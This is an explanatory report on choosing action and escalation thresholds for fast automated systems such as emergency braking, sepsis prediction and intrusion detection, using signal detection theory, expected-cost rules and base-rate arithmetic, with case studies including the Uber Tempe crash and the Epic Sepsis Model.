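# Setting action thresholds for AI systems that act fast on uncertain inputs

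## What an action threshold decides

An action threshold is the score at or above which an automated system acts or raises an alarm. The score, which the system computes from its inputs, represents how likely an event is (such as a car hitting something or a hospital patient deteriorating) or how likely the system's own answer is to be right. Many systems can also pass a case to a person, which they do when the probability that their answer is right falls below a second cut-off, the escalation threshold. People who build automatic brakes, patient monitors or AI agents that run commands on a computer have to set these thresholds before they know which cases will fall close to them.

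Action thresholds can be set using signal detection theory. According to Hansman's MIT lecture slides, *Information & Signal Detection Theory*, engineers first developed the theory for radar, where an operator had to judge whether a blip on a noisy screen was an aircraft, and it later became the basis for alarm design. Psychologists adopted it in the early 1950s to study how people decide on weak evidence.

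### From a shape on the road to a decision

Automatic emergency braking is a good case to follow. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), decided in 2024 to require it on all new cars and light trucks, which it expects to save at least 362 lives a year. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) explains that sensors measure how far away an object is and how fast it is moving, and software uses the closing distance and speed to work out whether a collision may be imminent.

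Picture a car doing 80 km/h at night when something low and dark turns up in its lane. The camera image is grainy and the radar echo is strong. It could be a person who has fallen, or a steel plate that a road crew has laid over a trench. Suppose the software turns all this into a score of 0.7. With a threshold of 0.6 the car brakes hard. With a threshold of 0.8 it rolls on and scores the next set of measurements a fraction of a second later. The road and the evidence are the same in both cars, and only a number that somebody chose months earlier differs. (Real systems may use a different scale, such as seconds to collision, but the logic does not change.)

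The score is uncertain because measurements are noisy. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) illustrates this with weights held in the hand. An 18-gram weight sometimes feels heavier than a 20-gram one because the nervous system adds random noise to each sensation. A person who then picks the wrong weight is reporting what they felt on that trial, not guessing. Sensor readings are noisy too, so a steel plate occasionally gets a high score and a pedestrian a low one. The scores of real obstacles and harmless scenes therefore overlap, and no threshold separates them cleanly.

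### Four outcomes and the rates that come from them

A case is either a real event or harmless, and the system either acts or holds back, so there are four possible outcomes. Acting on a real event is a hit, and holding back is a miss. Acting on a harmless case is a false alarm, and holding back is a correct rejection. The table shows invented counts for an automatic braking system that has scored 10,000 scenes.

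| | Brake acts | Brake holds back | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real obstacle | 90 hits | 10 misses | 100 |
| Harmless scene | 99 false alarms | 9,801 correct rejections | 9,900 |
| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

Four rates follow:

- The base rate is how often the event occurs among all the cases the system sees: 100 in 10,000, or 1%.
- The hit rate is the share of real events that the system flags: 90 in 100, or 90%.
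- The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that the system flags: 99 in 9,900, or 1%.
- The predictive value is the share of alarms that are true: 90 in 189, or about 48%.

The last two are easy to confuse. This brake has a false-alarm rate of 1%, yet 52% of its stops are unnecessary. The first figure divides the 99 false alarms by the number of harmless scenes, and the second divides them by the number of alarms. The figures differ so much because harmless scenes are far more common than alarms.

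Professionals writing in print confuse the share of alarms that are false with the share of non-events that trigger an alarm. *False alarms and close calls*, a paper on US weather warnings, puts the national "false alarm rate" for tornado warnings in 2003 at 0.76 and explains that only one warning in four came true. That figure is the share of warnings that were false. The share of tornado-free situations in which forecasters issued a warning must have been far smaller, because almost every hour in almost every county passes without a tornado. Readers therefore need to know the denominator to interpret a claim about false alarms. Differences in terminology between fields add to the confusion. According to *A Rose by Any Other Name*, a history of these measures, the hit rate is called "probability of detection" in meteorology, "recall" in machine learning and "sensitivity" in medicine.

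A hit rate also means little unless we know how often the system acts on harmless cases. Wixted gives the example of a memory test in which a participant studies 25 faces and then sees only those 25 again. Someone who answers "yes" every time gets a perfect score, even with no memory of the faces. A brake that fired at everything would also get a perfect score on a track where every test involves a real obstacle.

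This is one reason why NHTSA added two tests in which the right response is to do nothing. In one, the car drives at 80 km/h over an inch-thick steel plate in its lane. In the other, it passes between two stationary cars in the lanes on either side. The system may not add more than a quarter of a g of braking in either test. Suppliers objected that a manufacturer could program a car to pass any specific test of this kind, and NHTSA calls the pair "by no means comprehensive". Two tests cannot measure the false-alarm rate on real roads, but they do rule out a system that gets a high hit rate by braking for almost anything.

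### Why moving the threshold is a trade

Lowering the threshold makes the brake respond to more real obstacles, but also to more harmless scenes, because some of each that scored just under the old threshold now score above it. Raising it makes the brake respond to fewer of both. As long as the scores stay the same, no change to the threshold can reduce both misses and false alarms.

Changing the threshold to reduce one kind of error can greatly increase the other. Suppose that the scores of real obstacles and of harmless scenes each follow a bell curve of the same width, as in the simplest version of the theory. If designers lower the threshold of the brake in the table until it misses 2 obstacles instead of 10, its false alarms rise from 99 to about 600. If they instead raise the threshold until only 10 false alarms remain, misses rise from 10 to 30.

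Reducing both false alarms and misses requires better evidence. If the designers add a sensor that moves the two groups of scores one standard deviation farther apart, the brake could run with 10 false alarms and about 6 misses, fewer of both than at the start. The distance between the two groups, in standard deviations, is the system's discriminability, written d′ ("d prime"), and it does not depend on the threshold.

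Overall accuracy doesn't separate how well a system tells two cases apart from where its threshold is set. Wixted compares two hypothetical people in a memory test that mixes old and new faces. One recognizes 84% of the old faces and wrongly claims to recognize 16% of the new ones. The other says "old" much more readily, and gets 98% and 50%. Both tell old faces from new equally well, with a d′ of 2.0, and differ only in where they set the threshold. Yet the first is right 84% of the time and the second only 74%. Accuracy is even more misleading when the event is rare. The brake in the table is right in 98.9% of scenes, but a brake that never fired would be right in 99%.

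The choice of trade-off depends on how much harm each error does, and the arithmetic alone can't settle it. The discussion of these harms below includes a formula for making the choice. Designers sometimes change the threshold during an operation because the harm from an error changes. In Hansman's airliner example, the fire-alerting system suppresses alerts during take-off, when a false alarm is especially harmful.

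### What speed changes

In this report, a system is fast if waiting for more evidence or a person's answer would make its action too late to be useful, or if it makes decisions faster than anyone can check them. Even a system running on a slow computer can meet this definition. A program that sorts tumour scans in milliseconds does not meet it if a doctor will read them next week, because there is plenty of time before the results are needed.

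NHTSA's rule requires a car to stop in its tests without touching the vehicle or dummy pedestrian ahead. Carmakers and suppliers replied that this would force cars to brake from far away, when it is not yet clear that there is any danger. NHTSA did not expect this from well-designed systems and pointed out that a car keeps receiving data as it gets closer. That is true, but the new data can help prevent contact only if they arrive while the car still has room to stop. A faster car has to start braking farther away, because braking distance grows roughly with the square of speed.

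NHTSA has since become less confident, and in November 2026 it proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031. Its announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, reports that in preliminary tests, model year 2025 cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. These failures are misses, and they occur in conditions where the system has the least evidence or gets it latest. It is still unclear whether manufacturers can fix them without causing more needless braking, and the agency is asking for data on this.

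A deadline can also leave too little time to ask a person. In March 2018, for example, a test vehicle with Uber's experimental self-driving system killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the system first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified the pedestrian first as a vehicle, then also as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted the path correctly. When it registered a collision as imminent, 1.2 seconds before impact, it could no longer avoid the crash within its braking limits. Uber had designed the system not to use emergency braking just to make a crash less severe, and relied on the human operator to take over.

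The operator had been looking down towards a phone that was streaming a television show, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. An attentive operator might have noticed the pedestrian without being prompted, but the handover itself had little chance of working for anyone. The most common human response time in a distribution that Hansman reproduces is 1.07 seconds, during which a car at 80 km/h travels about 24 metres.

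Fear of false alarms contributed to this. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes a feature called "action suppression", which Uber's engineers had added to keep the car from making violent manoeuvres in response to false alarms. It delayed any planned braking for one second while it alerted the operator. That delay used up most of the time left before the crash, though waiting a second to collect more evidence would have been sensible with ten seconds available.

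Speed also increases the number of decisions a system makes. If an automatic brake has a false-alarm rate of one in a million scenes, a fleet of a million cars that each score a thousand scenes a day will make a thousand needless stops every day, any of which could cause a rear-end crash. Each car makes one only about every three years, so its driver will probably dismiss it as a fluke. Somebody has to collect reports from the whole fleet to see the pattern. Unlike one driver's bad judgement, a badly placed threshold repeats the same error in every copy of the software until an engineer changes it.

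### Who acts, and who can stop it

The same threshold does different work depending on how designers divide the job between machine and person.

The machine may act alone, as automatic braking effectively does in the last second before a crash. The system applies the brakes if the driver has not responded to a warning, and nobody has time to override it. The threshold is then the only safeguard, and every false alarm triggers a full unneeded action.

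In other systems, the machine raises an alarm and a person acts. Forward collision warning, which doesn't apply the brakes, works this way, and so do terrain warnings in aircraft cockpits. Hansman gives approximate times for the terrain warnings: a first caution about 45 seconds ahead and an order to pull up at about 22 seconds, which leaves the pilot time to respond. A false alarm does less harm than an unneeded emergency stop, but the hit rate that matters is now that of the machine and the person together. If the system flags 90% of real obstacles and drivers respond in time to 80% of those warnings, together they deal with 72% of the obstacles. Too many unnecessary alerts lower that rate further, because people come to distrust the system and respond later, a pattern known in hospitals as alarm fatigue.

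In the remaining design, the machine acts without waiting for approval, and a person can stop it. One example is an AI agent that works through a list of commands while its user watches, with a stop button at hand. Another was the Uber car on an ordinary stretch of road. The person protects against false alarms only while paying attention, and only if there is time to step in before the harm is done. The NTSB found that Uber could check afterwards whether its operators had been watching the road, but rarely did. Uber had also removed the second operator from its test cars, which made the remaining operator's task harder.

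Real products combine these arrangements. NHTSA requires a warning and automatic braking in the same car, along with a function that adds force when the driver is braking too gently. In that last case, the person has already decided to brake and the machine only adds force. Combined systems can fail when they switch from one arrangement to another. In Tempe, the car drove itself under a supervisor who could intervene. Then, with 1.2 seconds left, it switched to sounding an alarm and relied on the supervisor to act.

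Where should the threshold be set, given the costs of each error and the rarity of most emergencies? How far can anyone trust the score that is compared with it? When is it worth asking a person or waiting for more evidence? What happens to the best threshold once people start to ignore the alarms?

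## Choosing a threshold from the costs of error

A designer can calculate the best action threshold from the costs of the two errors, the base rate and how the scores of real events and harmless cases overlap. According to Landy's chapter, also called *Signal Detection Theory*, the first papers on the theory, in 1954, came out of work on signals in noisy communication channels, and a 1966 textbook by Green and Swets summarized them. Wixted traces the older idea that a sensation is a noisy measurement to Gustav Fechner, who studied perception in the mid-1800s.

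### Two curves and one cut-off

Suppose an automatic brake combines its camera and radar data into one raw score, which measures the strength of the evidence but is not yet a probability. In the standard version of the theory, the raw scores of harmless scenes follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of real obstacles follow a second bell curve of the same width, with an average of d′. A d′ of 2 is good by the standards of existing tests. Scurich, John and Burns collected published values in *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory* and found that common diagnostic tests usually fall between 1 and 2, and rarely reach 3. Tornado forecasts had a d′ of 1.0, and the PSA blood test for prostate cancer had a d′ of 2.0.

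Each threshold gives a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, and plotting the first against the second for every threshold produces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. With a d′ of 2, a strict threshold of 2.5 gives a hit rate of 31% and a false-alarm rate of 0.6%. A threshold of 1.0 gives 84% and 16%, and a threshold of 0 gives 98% and 50%. The two people in Wixted's memory test are at the last two points, so they share a curve. A system with better evidence has a curve closer to the top left corner, where the hit rate is 100% and the false-alarm rate is zero.

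The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen real event scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. It is 92% when d′ is 2. Wixted recommends the area rather than d′ for much practical work, because real scores often don't form two bell curves of equal width.

When nobody sets the threshold, inspectors can apply very different ones, as a large US Air Force study from the 1970s shows. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) describes how researchers took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases, where 121 technicians looked for cracks with ultrasound and 133 used another imaging method. Some technicians flagged almost none of the uncracked specimens and others flagged almost all of them. The bases also differed in skill, but the technicians' thresholds varied so much that their results covered nearly the whole ROC graph.

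### The expected-cost rule

Suppose that, given the evidence, the probability of a real obstacle is p. Braking is a mistake only if the scene is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FA, where C_FA is the cost of a false alarm. Holding back is a mistake only if the obstacle is real, so its expected cost is p × C_miss. Braking has the lower expected cost when

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

If a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, the system should act whenever the probability of a real event is above 1/21, or about 4.8%.

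The base rate does not appear in this formula because p already includes it. A system that produces only a raw score needs another step. The likelihood ratio is the height of the obstacle curve at a given score divided by the height of the harmless curve. At a raw score of 1.8, with a d′ of 2, the ratio is about 5, so scores like that are about five times as common among real obstacles as among harmless scenes. Bayes' rule states that the odds of an event after seeing the evidence are the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Putting this into the first formula gives an equivalent rule, which is to act when

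likelihood ratio > ((1 − base rate) / base rate) × (C_FA / C_miss)

Swets and colleagues credit this result to a 1954 paper by Peterson, Birdsall and Fox. The likelihood ratio is the slope of the ROC curve at the threshold. So if the right-hand side is 5, the designer should keep lowering the threshold as long as each extra percentage point of false alarms adds at least 5 percentage points to the hit rate.

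"Cost" here means the extra cost of being wrong instead of right. Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, give the example of a disease with no effective treatment. Missing the disease may do little more harm than finding it, however terrible the disease is. Similarly, correctly detecting a hazard brings little benefit if braking can no longer slow the car enough to matter.

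### A worked example

Suppose a system has a d′ of 2, a base rate of 1 in 100, and misses that are 20 times as costly as false alarms. It should act only when the likelihood ratio exceeds 99 × 1/20, or 4.95. For two bell curves of equal width, Landy gives the matching cut-off on the raw score as d′/2 + ln(ratio)/d′, which here is 1 + 1.60/2, or about 1.80. At that cut-off, the hit rate is about 58% and the false-alarm rate about 3.6%.

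The table compares this threshold with alternatives over 10,000 cases, 100 of them real events. The unit of cost is one false alarm, and the totals use unrounded counts.

| Threshold on raw score | Misses | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (midway between the curves) | 16 | 1,571 | 1,888 |
| 1.8 (from the rule) | 42 | 356 | 1,197 |
| 2.5 | 69 | 61 | 1,444 |
| Never act | 100 | 0 | 2,000 |

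The best threshold, 1.8, misses 42% of the events even though a miss is so costly, because lowering it further would add more than 20 false alarms for each additional event caught. Most of the system's alarms are already false, as is normal for rare events. Better evidence helps much more than any change of threshold. With a d′ of 3 and the threshold recalculated, the hit rate rises to 83%, the false-alarm rate falls to 2.1%, and the total cost drops to about 540.

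### Moving a system to a new population

The probability threshold depends only on costs, but the raw-score threshold also depends on the base rate. If the system in the example moves to a place where the event happens in 1 case in 10, the best raw-score threshold drops from 1.80 to 0.60, and the hit rate rises to 92%. If the event happens in 1 case in 1,000, the threshold rises to 2.96 and the hit rate falls to 17%. The probability threshold is 4.8% in all three places. A system that reports probabilities can therefore keep its threshold when it moves, as long as someone updates the base rate it uses to calculate them.

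Test makers have kept the same thresholds even when the costs of error and the infection rate changed. Swets and colleagues describe early HIV blood tests, whose manufacturers chose thresholds for screening donated blood. The thresholds stayed the same when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people, although throwing away a pint of good blood is very different from telling a healthy person that they may have HIV. They also stayed the same across groups whose estimated infection rates ranged from 30 to 45,000 per 100,000. With costs held constant, the best likelihood-ratio cut-off would have been about 3,000 for the group with the lowest rate and nearly 1 for the group with the highest.

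Intuition is not a good substitute for calculating a threshold. Landy reports that when experimenters change the base rate or the payoffs, people usually move their thresholds in the right direction but not far enough. Airport baggage screeners have an especially hard job because the harm of missing a bomb is a reason to set a low threshold, but the rarity of bombs is a reason to set a high one.

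### Other ways to choose

A designer who doesn't want to quantify the harm of a miss can cap one kind of error and minimize the other. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that, for any cap on the false-alarm rate, a threshold on the likelihood ratio gives the highest possible hit rate. On an ROC graph, the designer finds the cap on the horizontal axis and reads the hit rate off the curve above it. The method also works in reverse. In *A State-Space Approach to Optimal Level-Crossing Prediction for Linear Gaussian Processes*, a NASA paper on warning of failures in complex machinery, Martin (2010) fixes the share of events the system must detect and looks for the alarm rule with the fewest false alarms. The best rule is to raise an alarm whenever the probability of the event passes a set level.

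A cap on one kind of error is easy to explain and to check, but it can cause many errors of the other kind. Scurich and colleagues consider an airport that sends low-risk passengers through a quicker check. If the risk score has a d′ of 1 and the airport allows no more than 1% of the riskier passengers through the quicker check, about 90% of the low-risk ones end up in the ordinary queue. Ignoring the other error altogether is worse. Swets and colleagues found that buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly specified a high hit rate and no limit on false alarms, and that manufacturers were willing to supply such systems.

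Pauker and Kassirer proposed a medical version of the expected-cost rule, in which a doctor treats a patient when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H). B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't, so B corresponds to the cost of a miss and H to the cost of a false alarm. Their 1980 paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derives two thresholds for choosing between withholding treatment, testing further and treating at once. Testing further resembles an AI system's option of asking a person.

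Doctors have not used the model much. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, note that its thresholds have seemed implausibly different from the ones doctors apply. They suggest that double counting is part of the problem. For example, doctors diagnose a recurrent blood clot by finding the event that the treatment should prevent, so the calculation can count the same harm twice, as the disease and as its consequence. Designers of automatic systems could make the same mistake if they define an "event" by the damage it does.

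Net benefit, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006 as part of "decision curve analysis", puts hits and false alarms on one scale. In this report's terms, the formula in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* is

net benefit = hit rate × base rate − false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate) × t/(1 − t)

where t is the probability threshold. In the worked example, t/(1 − t) is 1/20. Over 10,000 cases the system gets 58 hits and 356 false alarms, and 356/20 is about 18, so it does as much good as 40 hits with no false alarms at all. Acting on every case would score about −395, and never acting would score 0.

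*Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* calls the weight on false alarms an "exchange rate" and suggests finding it by asking about common medical practice. Analysts can also plot net benefit over a range of thresholds. If one model does better at every threshold a reasonable person might choose, analysts can recommend it without settling the costs. This helps when the usual measures conflict, as in *Decision curve analysis*, where one of two models for predicting prostate cancer separated patients better but gave less accurate probabilities. A system in operation still needs a single threshold, though, and choosing it requires weighing the costs.

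### Reading the costs back from a threshold

Setting a threshold amounts to choosing a ratio between the harms of the two kinds of error, even if the ratio is never stated. The most common objection to choosing a threshold this way is that nobody agrees on those harms. *Decision curve analysis revisited* calls the ratio "typically subjective" and expects it to differ between clinicians and between patients.

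For a system that reports accurate probabilities, a threshold of t is the best choice only if a miss is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm. The two cars that came upon a dark shape in the road had thresholds of 0.6 and 0.8. If their scores were accurate probabilities, these thresholds would be right only if a needless stop were 1.5 and 4 times as bad, respectively, as failing to brake for a real obstacle, and a carmaker would probably not defend either ratio in public.

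For a raw score, the calculation needs the base rate and the likelihood ratio at the threshold. The braking system in the first table had a base rate of 1%, so the odds against a real obstacle were 99 to 1. Its hit rate was 90% and its false-alarm rate 1%, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 6.6 at the threshold on the equal-width model. Dividing 99 by 6.6 gives 15, so the threshold is right if a miss is as bad as 15 needless stops. Lowering it until the brake misses only 2 obstacles in 100 would be right if a miss were as bad as about 240 needless stops. It is easier for engineers, regulators and road users to have a sensible argument about whether 15 or 240 is closer than about a raw score.

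The same calculation shows that a fixed cap on false alarms implies a particular ratio between the costs of the two errors. Kaivanto and Steel calculate that when d′ is 2 and the false-alarm rate is 5%, the likelihood ratio at the threshold is 3.63. With a base rate of 1 in 100, a 5% cap is right if a miss is 27 times as costly as a false alarm. With a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a miss would have to be 275 times as costly.

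They add that the implied ratio is the one that would justify the threshold, and may not be the one its designers had in mind. Many thresholds are just habits or supplier defaults. The threshold in breast screening may have developed through practice. *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* found that the average radiologist in its data judged 2.26% of examinations abnormal. Cancer detection climbs steeply until that rate reaches about 2%, and levels off between 2% and 3%. The average rate therefore looks sensible, but whether it is the best one depends on how many extra recalls are worth accepting to find one more cancer.

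The ratio also doesn't have to be exact. In the worked example, a miss is 20 times as costly as a false alarm. A designer who uses a ratio of 10 ends up with a total cost only 6% above the minimum, and one who uses 40 ends up 9% above it. But a ratio of 200 raises the total to about 2,700, which is worse than never acting. Rough agreement on costs is therefore enough, as long as the parties are within a factor of two or three of each other.

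### Whose costs, and how large

A harder objection is that the two errors often hurt different people. Kaivanto and Steel reproduce 1991 estimates of the costs of testing for lead poisoning. A missed case cost $6,159 in total, and one that doctors caught and treated cost $4,361, so each miss cost an extra $1,798. A false alarm cost only $105 more than a correct all-clear. These figures give a probability cut-off of about 5.5%.

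However, nearly all the harm of a miss was indirect, such as lost earning power later in life. In direct medical costs alone, a missed case cost $63 and a treated one $1,463. A payer who counted only medical bills would save money on every missed case and have no financial reason to flag anyone. The formula doesn't determine whose losses count, but using it makes that choice visible, so people affected by it can object.

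Using one threshold for everybody can also be unfair. Tuberculosis was 15 times as common in Rio de Janeiro's state prisons in 2003 as in the general population. Kaivanto and Steel argue that applying the general population's threshold to a high-risk group like this can amount to valuing its members' lives less. With the same cut-off on the raw score, the implied cost of a miss is roughly one-fifteenth as high for a prisoner as for someone outside.

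Costs also vary from case to case. Djulbegovic and colleagues handle this by giving each patient a weight for how bad the treatment's harms are compared with the disease's. Suppose a blood thinner causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients and prevents 80% of clots (invented figures). A patient who thinks a bleed is as bad as a clot should take it if the risk of a clot is above 2.5%. For a patient who thinks a bleed is twice as bad, the threshold is 5%. An automatic system can do something similar by using a different threshold for each action. It might warn the driver at a low probability, brake gently at a higher one, and brake hard only at the highest.

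The formula also assumes that events don't depend on the threshold, but attackers adapt to it. According to Scurich and colleagues, the US Transportation Security Administration chooses passengers for quicker screening partly by risk score and partly at random, so that nobody can find a score that guarantees it. The randomness makes the system harder to exploit but somewhat less accurate for ordinary passengers.

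Catastrophic errors cause the most serious difficulty. If a miss is a million times as bad as a false alarm, the system should act once the probability reaches one in a million, which could mean acting almost all the time. Swets and colleagues discuss this problem for cracks in aircraft wings. Weighing lives against money suggests a low threshold, but cracks are so rare that even a moderate or strict threshold can produce more false alarms than an airline could handle.

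An irreversible action creates the opposite problem. Suppose an AI agent is about to delete files it has classified as unwanted, and deleting the wrong ones is 999 times as bad as leaving unwanted ones in place. It should delete only if it is at least 99.9% likely to be right. To check that the agent is right 99.9% of the time when it gives that probability, its developers would need thousands of past cases with scores that high, and few teams will have them. Expected loss also treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 1,000 files as equal to the certain loss of one, but many owners would rather lose the one.

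When one kind of error is irreversible, it makes sense to cap its rate first and minimize expected cost within that limit. Changing the action is often even better. If the agent moves files to a recoverable folder instead of deleting them, the user can undo a false alarm in a few minutes without losing data, so the agent can safely act at a much lower probability.

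## Why most alarms about rare events are false

The best threshold in the worked example produces 58 hits and 356 false alarms in 10,000 cases, so only about 14% of its alarms are true. Harmless cases outnumber real events by 99 to 1, and at that ratio even a low false-alarm rate produces more false alarms than there are events to find. Someone who had to answer those alarms might well mistake this for a broken detector or a badly chosen threshold.

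### Bayes' rule for predictive value

Bayes' rule turns the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the base rate into a predictive value:

predictive value = (hit rate × base rate) / (hit rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

The share of alarms that are correct equals the share of all cases that are hits divided by the share of all cases that raise an alarm. With a hit rate of 58%, a false-alarm rate of 3.6% and a base rate of 1 in 100, this is 0.0058 / (0.0058 + 0.0356), or 14%.

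The odds form of the rule is quicker. It multiplies the prior odds (the odds before any alarm) by the likelihood ratio, which for an alarm is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. Here the prior odds are 1 to 99 and the ratio is about 16, so the odds that an alarm is true are about 1 to 6. *Comparison of Bayesian approaches for developing prediction models in rare disease* describes a tool for finding a rare form of diabetes. The tool's developers used the odds form with a base rate of 0.7%. At that base rate, an alarm has to be 142 times as common among people with the disease as among people without it for half of the alarms to be true.

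A threshold can be right even when its alarms have a low predictive value. At the worked example's 4.8% cut-off, about 1 in 21 of the weakest alarms is true, and stronger alarms raise the average to 14%. Requiring half of all alarms to be true would mean raising the threshold from 1.8 to 2.9. The hit rate would then fall to 18%, and the total cost would rise from 1,197 to about 1,650.

Now suppose the event becomes ten times rarer, at 1 in 1,000, while the costs stay the same. The table shows rounded figures for 100,000 cases, 100 of which are real events.

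| Choice | Events caught | False alarms | Predictive value | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old threshold (1.80) | 58 | 3,590 | 1.6% | 4,430 |
| Use the new best threshold (2.96) | 17 | 156 | 10% | 1,820 |
| Raise d′ to 3 and recalculate the threshold | 58 | 252 | 19% | 1,100 |
| Never act | 0 | 0 | none | 2,000 |

Keeping the old threshold costs more than twice as much as having no detector. The new best threshold costs only 9% less than never acting, and with it the detector raises no alarm for 83 of the 100 events. A designer in this position should ask whether the detector is worth installing before tuning its threshold.

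Better evidence again helps most, as the third row shows, but making false alarms less harmful also helps. If a redesign cut the harm from each one to a tenth, for example by replacing an emergency stop with light braking, the best threshold would return to 1.80 and the hit rate to 58%, though nearly all the alarms would still be false.

Designers can also filter out some harmless cases before scoring. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* explains that the disease is far more common among clinic patients with a distinctive rash and a high fever than in the general public, so a positive test for one of these patients is more likely to be correct. This works only if the filter uses information that the score doesn't. If the score already includes the rash and fever, most of the people the filter removes would have scored low anyway.

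### Collision warnings and computer intrusions

Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) noted that even very sensitive detectors with strict thresholds often have a low predictive value. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) applied this argument to cars in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. Cheap, reliable radars and better algorithms had made it possible to combine a high hit rate with a low false-alarm rate, but they argued that most warnings could still be false because collisions are so rare, and that drivers dislike false warnings.

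*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) calculates what share of alarms would be true for software that detects break-ins on a computer network. Its example is a small site with a few dozen users, whose machines write a million log records a day. If there are two intrusions a day and each leaves traces in ten records, the base rate is 20 in a million. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about 66% of alarms are true if the detector catches every intrusion, and 58% if its hit rate is 70%. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are true, even with a perfect hit rate.

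The false-alarm rate matters much more than the hit rate because the hit rate can only vary between 0 and 100%, while false-alarm rates can differ by factors of a thousand. Axelsson compared his requirement with published tests and found that several detectors had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high. A few came close to the target, though he doubted that results from test networks would hold elsewhere. His base rate was also an assumption, and he called for measurements to replace it. He recommended judging false alarms against the number of intrusions a site expects, since a rate that seems tiny can still produce a hundred false alarms for every two real ones.

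This lesson has been slow to spread. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, complains that people in the field still lack a clear idea of what counts as a low false-alarm rate. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious commands that raised far more false alarms than its developers expected, which they later traced to the base rate. They advise accepting the extra alarms and having analysts sort through them, because stricter models might miss real attacks. That is reasonable if the analysts have time to look at every alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* addresses the opposite concern, that acting on every signal is too expensive, and proposes rules for waiting before responding.

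### The Epic Sepsis Model

Hospitals provide much better data on real alarms. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment can save lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes medical-records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

The first version performed poorly in a test on 38,455 hospital stays cited in *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*. It caught 33% of cases, and 12% of its alarms were correct. Its area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.63, where guessing would give 0.5.

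*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covers 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston. The model raised an alert in 7,183 of them. In 550 of those visits the patient developed sepsis within six hours, which gives a predictive value of 7.6%. Counting sepsis at any time in the hospital stay raises the number of true alerts to 2,253 and the predictive value to 31%. But about half of those 2,253 alerts came after the sepsis had begun, and so gave no advance warning.

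In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can tune on data from their own past patients. By August 2025, organizations with 731 hospitals were using it. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The encounters came from four US health systems: the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University (OHSU), Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. To compare the sites, they found the score at each one that would give a hit rate of 60%.

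| Health system | Base rate | Score giving a 60% hit rate | False-alarm rate | Predictive value | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 17% | 13% | 0.82 |
| OHSU | 6.4% | 29 | 12% | 26% | 0.85 |
| Emory | 3.5% | 37 | 6% | 25% | 0.90 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 4% | 20% | 0.92 |

The second version did better than the first at every site, but between 74% and 87% of the patients it flagged did not develop sepsis. The threshold needed for the same hit rate ranged from 14 to 37 on a 100-point scale across the four health systems, although each had tuned the model to its own patients. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases with Emory's threshold, and Emory would have had more false alarms with Michigan's.

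The base rate explains only some of the differences in predictive value between sites. MetroHealth had the lowest base rate but a higher predictive value than Michigan, because its false-alarm rate was about a quarter of Michigan's. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model performs worse on infections that begin in hospital and on the complex patients whom specialist centres like Michigan treat.

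The 60% hit rate also somewhat overstates how many sepsis cases the model catches. The study left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model's scores are unreliable at that point. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If they count as misses, the hit rate there is about 42%.

### Scoring the same patient every 15 minutes

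The figures in the table count each hospital stay once. But the model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, and nurses and doctors have to respond to individual alerts. When Wong and colleagues treated each score as a separate prediction of sepsis in the next four hours, the predictive value fell to between 2% and 4%. Staff would have to evaluate between 24 and 69 alerts to find one that was correct.

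Most of this drop comes from a lower base rate. At Michigan, 4.1% of the stays studied involved sepsis, but sepsis begins only once in a stay that may last days, so very few scores come within four hours of its onset. Applying Bayes' rule to the published rates gives a base rate of roughly 1 in 400 scores.

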